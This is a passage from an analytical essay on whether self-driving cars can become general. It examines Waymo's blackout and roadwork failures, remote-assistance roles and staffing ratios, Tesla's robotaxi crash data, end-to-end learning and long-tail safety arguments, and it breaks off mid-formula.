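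A few of the stops hindered emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Two other cars obstructed fire crews, one of them at the substation fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and mostly waited on hold. The agency cautioned that its records couldn't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

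This happened mostly because many cars acted alike. The cars could recognise a dark signal, and engineers had written a rule for it. Asking for confirmation was reasonable for any single car, but hundreds of cars asked the same small group of people at the same time. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes at dark intersections, but they don't all stop to wait for the same few people to respond. If the sceptic counts only strange objects and odd manoeuvres as the hard part of driving, they would miss this kind of problem, which gets worse as fleets grow.

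Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them, which should help in the next power cut. In the Insurance Journal article, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer and autonomous technology expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand some proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

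### Freeway roadworks

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones closing off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception error, and the second is a badly set priority, like the one that led cars to drive past school buses.

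Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, changed the driving priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. It also tried to identify planned roadworks in advance. Waymo stated in its recall report that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but the press dated the service's return to late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on another freeway, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and several officers had to block it with their cars.

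Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones and that there were no collisions. This failure still supports the sceptics' case more than the others do. Roadworks are common and marked with signs, cones and lights, and most competent drivers would have coped with these. Waymo knew about the problem, had issued a recall over it, and released a fix that wasn't enough. But six months of trouble with one kind of situation is weak evidence about what engineers can achieve in twenty years. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will reconsider the ban once the company can demonstrate an improvement.

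### Baidu's taxis and Aurora's trucks

Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, as many as Waymo had reported that April. Its largest operation is in Wuhan, and like Waymo, it expands one approved area at a time. Because a second company has reached a similar result with its own software and in very different traffic, it is hard to attribute Waymo's success to the wide, dry streets of Phoenix. Baidu says its purpose-built car, the RT6, costs under $30,000. Much less is publicly known about Apollo Go's failures than about Waymo's.

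Driverless freight is at an earlier stage than driverless taxis. Aurora, an American company that automates heavy trucks, began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. It later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso, and in October 2025 it announced that its trucks had passed 100,000 driverless miles. Waymo's taxis together drive several times that distance in a day. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said this observer would not drive. If so, the trucks still met the definition of driverless, but having someone behind the wheel makes this harder for outsiders to confirm.

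Like a mine operator, a trucking company can choose one route between known depots and study it thoroughly, but the trucking company can't decide who else uses the road. Freeways have few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic, but a loaded truck at full speed needs a very long distance to stop, and it meets the same roadworks that Waymo's cars have failed to handle. California's new rules require heavy trucks to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage, ten times the requirement for cars.

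### From chosen roads to any road

The taxis show that driverless vehicles can work on some open public roads. Whether they could drive anywhere depends on whether their operating domain keeps widening at a falling cost.

The area served by driverless taxis is clearly growing. Waymo went from a few markets to 15 in about two and a half years and opened three cities on the same day in September. In late October it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five cities over the following week. At that pace, it would cover the roughly 100,000 square miles of urban land in the United States in about eight years. Waymo can't keep up that pace at the moment, because that week's additions were a batch, but 2046 is far enough away to allow for slower growth. Mapping every town looks expensive but possible.

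The range of driving conditions covered has grown much less than the number of cities. Waymo added freeways and then lost them, and it responded to floods by avoiding them. Most of the new cities resemble the old ones in weather and street type, so their successful launches provide less evidence than their number suggests. A winter of ordinary service in Denver would be stronger evidence than launches in ten more Sun Belt cities, and so would a year of freeway service in which no driverless car entered a coned-off area.

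Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, and the available evidence conflicts. The set of sensors it presented in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29, five and six in the previous set, which should make each car cheaper. But Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Some of those miles may be preparation for new areas, and some may come from a growing fleet waiting for customers. Remote staff helped the cars about as often per mile in both quarters, and Waymo's remedy for roadworks gave those staff more ability to intervene, so part of the cost of driving in more places and conditions is paying remote staff.

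## What human supervision still does

Some critics refuse to call Waymo's cars autonomous because remote staff help them. This objection is relevant to the sceptic's first premise, that driverless vehicles succeed on closed sites where people supervise. "Supervise" can refer to several different jobs, and the clearest way to distinguish them is by who has to avoid a crash in the next second.

| Role | What the person does | Who has to avoid a crash in the next second | If the person doesn't respond |
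|---|---|---|---|
| Driver ready to take over | Watches the road from inside the car | The person | The car may crash |
| Remote driver | Steers and sets the speed over a data link | The person | The car has to stop itself |
| Remote assistant | Answers the car's questions or suggests a path | The software | The car carries on, waits or pulls over |
| Field staff | Go to a stuck car and move it | The software, until someone takes the wheel | The car stays where it is |

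### Four jobs

Level 2 systems, including Tesla's supervised one, depend on a driver who is ready to take over. If the driver looks away at the wrong moment, no one else is responsible for noticing the hazard. A good safety record therefore reflects both the driver and the software, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the software.

Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and four other companies gave the fullest public accounts of the remote jobs in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked how they used remote staff. Tesla said its staff could drive a car remotely as a last resort, for instance to move it out of a bad position. They can take control only when the car is almost stationary, and the software limits them to 10 mph.

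The low limit makes sense because a remote driver sees the road after a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an analysis of the letters by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about four metres at 30 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

Waymo told Markey that it didn't use remote drivers. But specially trained employees can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, though Waymo said nobody had done it outside training.

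Remote assistance is much more common. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends an assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The car carries out the chosen plan only if its own sensors show that the way is clear.

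In a collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car's software did the braking and a remote human assistant dealt with the aftermath. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

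Field staff take over when remote advice isn't enough, much as mine workers recover a stopped truck. In cities, police officers and firefighters sometimes do this work. The SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, says firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's speaker system. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. At a city hearing summarised by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agreed that first responders were having to do too much of this work.

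### The argument over Waymo's autonomy

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, suggested in an October 2025 interview that companies had only moved the person in the car to somewhere passengers couldn't see, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Other critics point out that a remote assistant can sometimes draw the path that a Waymo car follows, which looks a lot like driving.

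Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) replies that assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the software can reject their suggestions. In one case Waymo described to Markey, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company added that its software resolved the vast majority of requests before anyone answered. It also cited an audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which examined whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance and found that Waymo followed industry guidance.

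Waymo is very probably right that its cars avoid crashes without relying on remote assistants. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, and an assistant then needs seconds to read the request and reply, which is too slow to brake for a child.

The critics have a better case on judgement. All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it can't easily check an assistant's answer to a question that its own software couldn't answer confidently. So the assistant didn't help the car avoid an immediate collision, but did decide whether it obeyed the law a few seconds later.

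The senator's staff also suggested that the assistant might have had no American driving licence or been looking at an out-of-date picture. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no evidence of either and says the assistant was in Michigan. A simple human mistake is at least as plausible.

Aurora compares its assistants with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The comparison is fair for questions about an unusual road closure, which a good driver might also ask the depot about, but a competent driver wouldn't call anyone to ask whether the vehicle in front was a school bus with its lights flashing. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) rightly objects to treating the company's use of remote staff as a shameful admission. Level 4 allows advice from outside the car, so Waymo's cars still count as driverless, but general self-driving requires driving without human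 help, which they don't yet do.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

How much help the cars need is harder to establish. Markey asked the seven companies how often remote staff intervened, and all seven refused to give a figure. Waymo said only that its requests per mile had fallen and that it expected the decline to continue. Hubbard's figures for California don't show a decline, but they compare only two quarters, too few to establish a trend.

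Motional disclosed a little more, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The drop suggests that the cars became better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show that they needed less help overall, because the share would also fall if other kinds of request became more common.

Waymo also keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but it has published the numbers needed for a rough estimate. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. The fleet has since grown to about 4,000, but Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure.

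With one assistant for every 43 cars, at most 2.3% of Waymo's fleet can get help at any moment, assuming each assistant handles one request at a time. If only half the fleet is driving, the limit for those cars is about 4.7%. The real share could be far lower, since Waymo presumably keeps spare staff for busy periods.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said that staff were remotely assisting its cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise told CNBC that month that an assistance session began every four or five miles, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Vogt said the cars resolved many of their requests for help before a person had looked at them. Waymo's staffing would also allow its cars to be assisted 2–4% of the time, so its higher number of cars per assistant doesn't prove that its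 cars need less help than Cruise's did.

The ratio of cars to assistants helps in estimating cost, because each assistant's pay has to come out of the earnings of the cars he or she covers. It also gives a rough idea of how dependent the fleet is on people, but it is almost no guide to safety. Two fleets could both have 43 cars per assistant, but the cars in one might stop safely when nobody answers, while the cars in the other drive on into whatever confused them. Hiring more assistants would shorten the waits in both fleets without making the second fleet's software any safer.

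### When many cars ask at once

A company with enough remote assistants for the average number of requests can still run short at the peak. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark traffic signals during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. The number of requests they made is unknown, but if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the work would have occupied five or six assistants if spread evenly over eleven hours, or 58 if it all came within one hour. The one-hour peak would have left only about a dozen of Waymo's 70 assistants for all its other cars in the country. Waymo also sends each request only to an assistant with the right training, so the number available may have been much lower than 70.

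According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. They had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This is mostly fair, but engineers had designed the software to wait for human confirmation, so the management failure is hard to separate from the software's design.

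The other human roles came under strain at the same time. The SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, up from six the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because suspending service doesn't clear cars that are already stuck. One emergency dispatcher's call to Waymo's hotline lasted 53 minutes. Stuck cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

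Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Even a large number of assistants could struggle to do this if they handle each car as a separate request.

A company can prepare for a surge in requests for help by adding staff or running fewer cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitored how busy its assistants were and could call in more, move requests to another centre or make fewer cars available. Waymo can also move work between its four centres. Waymo now marks blacked-out districts for its cars, which is a more lasting remedy than adding staff because it makes the software less dependent on people.

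### When no answer comes

A better test than the ratio is what a vehicle does when it asks for help and nobody replies. A company has removed supervision, rather than moved it, to the extent that its vehicles stay safe without a reply. A Level 2 car fails this test because it needs an attentive driver at all times. Aurora says it designed its trucks to be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, when a request goes unanswered. Waymo, Motional and Zoox make similar claims about lost connections.

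Markey's office sees these planned stops as a concession that the vehicles rely on people. The vehicles do need people to continue some trips, but that doesn't mean they need people to avoid crashes. The San Francisco power cut tested this difference, and Waymo's cars did fairly well at avoiding collisions. The city's filing lists many delays and blocked vehicles but no crashes. The cars did worse on safety more broadly, because a stopped car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes can put someone's life at risk.

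Stopping isn't always simple, either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over, which was meant to make the car safe without human help, made the woman's injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the technical work into driver assistance.

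In the Austin school bus case, by contrast, the car stopped correctly and waited for an answer, but the answer was wrong. The car would probably have been safer if no answer had come. A vehicle can therefore pass the test and still do something dangerous on bad advice.

"Supervise" in the sceptic's premise is accurate only in a weak sense. Mines and Waymo both need people to handle cases the software can't, but neither has someone continuously watching each vehicle, ready to take over. A car that stopped safely whenever it was unsure would need no supervision to avoid crashes, but it would fall short of Level 5 because a competent driver would often have kept going.

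## Attempts to build a car that drives anywhere

Waymo first removed the driver in a few places and has been adding places since. Other developers, of which Tesla is the best known, start by training one network to drive on any road. They keep a person at the wheel while the network still makes mistakes, and hope to remove the person once the mistakes are rare enough. Wayve, a British company, takes a similar approach. This approach is the most direct attempt at general self-driving because, if it works, nobody will have to prepare a city before cars can drive there.

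### How a network learns to drive

In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor data into steering and speed, with few hand-written steps in between. Training starts with recordings of people driving, which pair the car's sensor data with what the driver did next. The network outputs a path for the next few seconds from the sensor data, and training adjusts the network's settings to bring that path closer to the driver's. After many millions of examples, the network will usually slow down for a cyclist, even though no engineer wrote a rule about cyclists.

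This stage, called imitation learning, has a well-known weakness. Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb. A network that steers slightly wrong puts the car in a position that was rare in the training data. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

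In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how mistakes can compound when a system learns by imitation. Suppose a network trained to copy human drivers makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps in familiar situations, and a drive has T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number of wrong steps would be εT. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too, and the expected number is about εT²/2. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.06 without after-effects, but about 18 in the worst case. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the worst-case number. Real cars often recover, but compounding mistakes can make a network drive badly even when it closely matches human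 drivers on recorded data.

Engineers teach driving networks to recover from their own mistakes. In 2016, Nvidia's researchers put extra cameras on the left and right of the car and paired their images with steering back towards the centre of the lane. Another method is to let the network drive, collect the situations it gets into, and have an expert supply the right action for each. A third is reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the network tries different actions and the training process rewards progress and penalises collisions. A simulator can produce near-crashes that nobody would stage on a real road, but the training is less useful if the simulated road users don't behave like real ones.

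Testing goes through similar stages. Engineers first compare the network's choices with recorded human ones. This can't reveal compounding errors, because the network's choices don't affect what happens next in the recording. Engineers then test the network in a simulator, where its choices do affect what happens next, and later on real roads with a person ready to take over. Only the last stage, with nobody ready to take over, tests whether the car can drive without a person.

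### What more computing buys

Developers of these systems expect bigger networks and more data to remove most of the remaining mistakes. The best public evidence on this is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which describes 84 networks of different sizes trained on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

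The prediction error L fell as the amount of computing used in training, C, went up. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Here a and b are fitted numbers, with b negative, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing a company used. A curve like this has steeply diminishing returns. As an illustration, if b were −0.1 and L∞ were zero, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing. For each tenfold increase in computing, the best choice was a network about four times as large, trained on nearly three times as many examples.

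Adding the constant L∞ made the formula fit much better, so the networks may have been approaching a limit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the limit lay in traffic itself or in their method, such as the size of their dataset. Even a real limit on prediction wouldn't have to limit safety, because a careful driver who can't know whether an oncoming van will turn leaves room for both possibilities.

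The networks also drove a simulated car through 30-second scenes, and the number of failed scenes fell along a similar curve. This is encouraging, since earlier studies had often found that better scores on recorded data didn't lead to better driving. But the curve can't be read as a crash rate. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less far than the human driver had, so waiting too long at a junction counted the same as hitting a pedestrian. The networks worked from a prepared description of the road and the objects on it, so the study didn't test whether more computing would help a car recognise a construction zone.

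The study supports the developers' view that scale improves ordinary driving fairly predictably. It does not establish whether rare and serious mistakes decline at the same rate, and general self-driving depends mostly on reducing them.

### Tesla with a driver

Tesla switched its customers' cars to a largely end-to-end system in early 2024. The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes on most kinds of American road, and Tesla doesn't have to map each city in detail first. It is still a Level 2 system. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that 1.7 million customers were paying for it, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). A version with partial approval in China still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's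 Robovan Diner is coming to Superchargers, with one big catch* (2026).

These customers are also Tesla's main source of data. By February 2026 they had driven more than eight billion miles with the system, over three billion of them in cities, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). Musk said in January that safe unsupervised driving would require about ten billion miles of training data, because the rarest situations turn up only in very large amounts of driving.

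In October 2025 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's Full Self-Driving system had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. It was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In March 2026 the agency stepped up a separate investigation, of about 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects when glare or dust has degraded what its cameras can see. This followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

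The same article describes a crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If it was, the failure resembles the ones that took Waymo's cars off the freeways, though the Tesla's software and sensors are quite different from Waymo's.

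*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed and Tesla's driver assistance was in use, based on NHTSA data for January to September 2026. These crashes rose 186% in cities and 160% on highways from the year before. Customers were also using the system more, particularly in cities, so the increases alone can't show that it got worse. The distance the cars travel before the driver has to step in would be a much more useful measure, but Tesla doesn't publish it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had to use volunteers' logs to study how that distance was changing.

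### Tesla without a driver

Tesla started running some of its taxis without staff aboard on 22 January 2026, seven months after the service opened. By September it had removed staff from most of the service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The Bay Area exception is weak evidence about the software, because California requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts Tesla's total there since 2016 at 562.

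In early December Tesla's driverless cars were running in eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026) reports Tesla's claims of more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas and more than 10 million total driverless miles, up from 2 million at the end of September. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the Texas state registry listed 970 Tesla robotaxis on 25 October, including 463 Cybercabs. Ten million miles is less than 4% of what Waymo had driven by the end of June, but Tesla's cars were adding more than a million a week by November.

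Crash reports to NHTSA allow a rough check on the safety of Tesla's service. Fortune (2026) compared the 14 crashes up to mid-January, nearly all with staff aboard, with an estimated 800,000 miles driven. Motorhead counts 24 crashes without staff aboard by the end of September. Tesla reported a total of 380,000 miles without staff in its late-July update, and 2 million by the end of September in its third-quarter letter. The other two rows of the table use these figures.

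| Period | Staff in the car | Reported crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Nearly always | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Late January to July 2026 | No | 9 | 380,000 | 40,000 |
| August and September 2026 | No | 15 | 1.6 million | 100,000 |

Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than mileage. For the cars without staff, mileage in the table appears to have risen faster than crashes, although the numbers are small and the dates of the mileage figures are approximate. Salkunrakentaja cites Tesla's estimate that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis collide more often than that, but the comparison is harsh on them because companies have to report trivial bumps that most drivers would never mention.

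Most of these crashes happened at walking pace or below. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek, gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph across 43 robotaxi reports. In one crash, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and down the kerb. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), none happened on a highway, because Tesla kept the driverless service off highways. Cybercabs with test drivers had four more crashes, one at 53 mph in Philadelphia, but Tesla had the descriptions withheld as confidential.

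Tesla claims in its safety report that its driverless cars injured nobody in 3.1 million miles, and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries over that distance. According to Tesla Mag, the company counts only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, which explains how it can make this claim despite a driverless crash, recorded by Motorhead, that put someone in hospital. This is a reasonable way to look for crashes the software caused, but a fair comparison would count human drivers' crashes in the same way and on similarly slow streets. Tesla's claim that its cars hit no pedestrians or cyclists is weaker, because it expected human drivers to hit only 0.52 over that distance, which means an average driver would have had about a 60% chance of hitting none.

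Some of the remaining limits are practical. Tesla has dropped its night-time curfew and now offers rides around the clock (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). But a Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a trip of about five miles that would normally take 20 minutes by freeway (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). The trip took place in the spring, when the fleet was much smaller. In October NHTSA began reviewing a complaint that the robotaxis ignore speed limits in school zones (AutoSpies, *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*).

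The cars also still get stuck. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) lists five collisions while a remote operator was driving, including one with a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and another with a metal fence at 8 mph. The operators' mistakes caused the collisions, but in four of the five, according to Motorhead, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Musk acknowledged in December that remote staff still move stranded Cybercabs while Tesla works on software to free them, as Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) reports. He gave this as a reason to sell the car cautiously, since an owner can't get in and drive it away.

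### One network in many cities

Wayve has tested more directly whether its software can drive in unfamiliar places. In an early test, the company trained a network on driving in London and then tried it in Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester, where the company had not collected data or made detailed maps. Wayve later brought the software to the United States and said that about 500 hours of American driving data had raised its performance there to the British level. Wayve says it then drove in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan during 2025, and that most of them were new to the software.

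Wayve has shown that its software can drive in unfamiliar cities with a trained person supervising at the wheel. Waymo, which maps cities carefully, would need many years to prepare that many. Wayve's network must have learned something general about lanes, junctions and other drivers, since it couldn't have memorised streets it had never seen. But we can't tell from the number of cities how often the supervisor had to step in, or how serious the mistakes would have been otherwise. This is a real achievement, but it is much closer to Tesla's supervised customer system than to Waymo's driverless taxis.

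### Cars that use language models

Unfamiliar scenes are difficult partly because a car must understand them as well as detect everything in them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two stretches of empty road. One is a highway lane beside a queue of traffic, where a car may reasonably go ahead. The other runs between a school and a waiting school bus just after lessons have ended, so children may step out from behind parked cars. Sensors detect much the same empty space in both, but a driver who knows about schools will slow down near the school. Ullrich and colleagues think people are still better at this kind of understanding.

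Networks trained on text and images from the internet have learned a lot about schools, floods and police officers' gestures, and developers are trying to use that knowledge for driving. In 2024 Waymo's researchers adapted Google's Gemini model to take in camera images and write out a path for the car as text. The experimental system, EMMA, did well on standard driving benchmarks, but it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing.

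A more practical design uses the language model in a slower, advisory role. In a version Waymo described in December 2025, a fast network combines data from all the sensors, and a second model, built with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the fast network may find enough room to drive past, while the second model recognises the danger and favours another route. Developers can also use a large model only during training, to label rare scenes or explain what a driver did, and then train a smaller network that is fast enough for the car.

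These methods address a weakness of imitation, because a network can learn what a fire is without recordings of cars driving past one. So far the public evidence for them consists mostly of demonstrations and test scores. A month after Waymo described its design, one of its cars still had to query a remote assistant about the school bus in Austin. The language model's role that day isn't public, but having one evidently didn't remove the need for remote assistance.

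### Is better AI a shortcut?

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried the same tools as its rivals and found that "pure end-to-end systems" didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best models still make things up, and that a car can't try again after a wrong answer. Waymo had also found that its models perceived their surroundings much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. He thinks better AI can't make up for missing information from sensors or detailed maps.

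There is a good engineering argument for dividing the software into separate parts that detect objects, predict movements and plan a path. Engineers can test each part against its own specification. A single network offers far fewer places to check, so it's harder to find out why it failed or to be confident that a correction hasn't damaged something else. Ullrich and colleagues make this point, but they add that the advantage shrinks as the parts come to depend on one another. In Waymo's school bus failures, for example, an improvement in prediction disrupted a priority elsewhere in the software.

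Waymo's results also support him. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes press coverage of a safety report in which Waymo claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. Nobody has shown comparable results with cameras alone. But Waymo differs from Tesla in its sensors, maps, software and choice of roads, so its record isn't enough to tell which of these is indispensable. Axios points out that Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a safety standard based on long testing and expensive sensors would favour the company that already has both.

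Developers of end-to-end systems reply that city-by-city work is temporary. They argue that every mile a customer drives can provide training data, that an improvement to the network applies on every road at once, and that general-purpose models should supply the knowledge that driving data lacks. Waymo's history partly supports this view, since the company has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones. Thirumalai rejected only "pure" end-to-end driving, and he was describing what Waymo had found so far, so the approach could still improve a lot before 2046.

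Tesla's experience suggests that it doesn't yet have a car that can drive anywhere. At the pace of early 2026, its customers would have passed Musk's ten billion miles within about half a year. In December the driverless service was still opening one city at a time and avoiding highways, although Musk wrote that highway driving was "coming soon", according to Fakti's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. Permits and caution explain some of this. But Texas and Florida are permissive states, and if Tesla trusted its software on any road there, it would have little reason to keep it off highways. Musk now predicts that driving without supervision will work worldwide in 2027. In 2015 he said it would arrive by 2017, according to Wilkins (2025) in *Tesla Executive Admits That Self-Driving Is Going Nowhere Fast*.

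A fairer test of the shortcut would be a driverless service that opened in a new region, highways included, without months of local preparation and with a crash record no worse than in its existing region. No company has done this. Tesla and Wayve have shown that one system can drive in many places with a supervisor, and Waymo, Baidu and now Tesla have shown that cars can drive in a few places without one. General self-driving means driving in many places without a supervisor, and the supervised record is a poor guide to how close that is. If a system needs a person to take over once every 1,000 miles, a customer who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in about once a month and may think the car almost drives itself. A fleet using the same system with nobody at the wheel, covering a million miles a week, would need someone to take over a thousand times a week.

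## Rare situations and the proof of safety

A car that needs a person to take over once every 1,000 miles already handles almost every situation it meets. The situations it can't handle are individually rare, but sceptics think there are too many for engineers to address one by one. They also think no practical amount of testing could show that the remaining mistakes are rare enough. These two claims need separate evidence, because a car could be safe even if nobody could prove it.

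### Why fixing one surprise at a time may not work

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to tell whether it is waiting in traffic or stuck in a procession. Situations like this make up the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps encountering them. Waymo equates its 270 million driverless miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so an event the average driver meets once in a lifetime should have happened to its cars about 300 times.

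In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argued that the long tail of rare situations could make the usual way of developing self-driving cars fail. In that approach, engineers drive until the software fails, fix the cause and drive again. For example, two cars might each meet a surprise every 1,000 miles. If the first car's surprises come from 100 equally common kinds, its engineers will almost certainly have seen and fixed every kind after a million miles and 1,000 surprises. If the second car's surprises come from 100,000 equally common kinds, its engineers will have fixed only about 1,000 kinds after the same distance, and the car will still meet surprises about 99% as often as it did at first.

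Real roads are between these extremes, with some common kinds of trouble and very many rare ones. The argument also assumes that each kind needs its own fix. If a network that has learned to avoid a fallen ladder also avoids a fallen sofa, far fewer kinds need their own fix.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have missed without knowing how long it is. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then:

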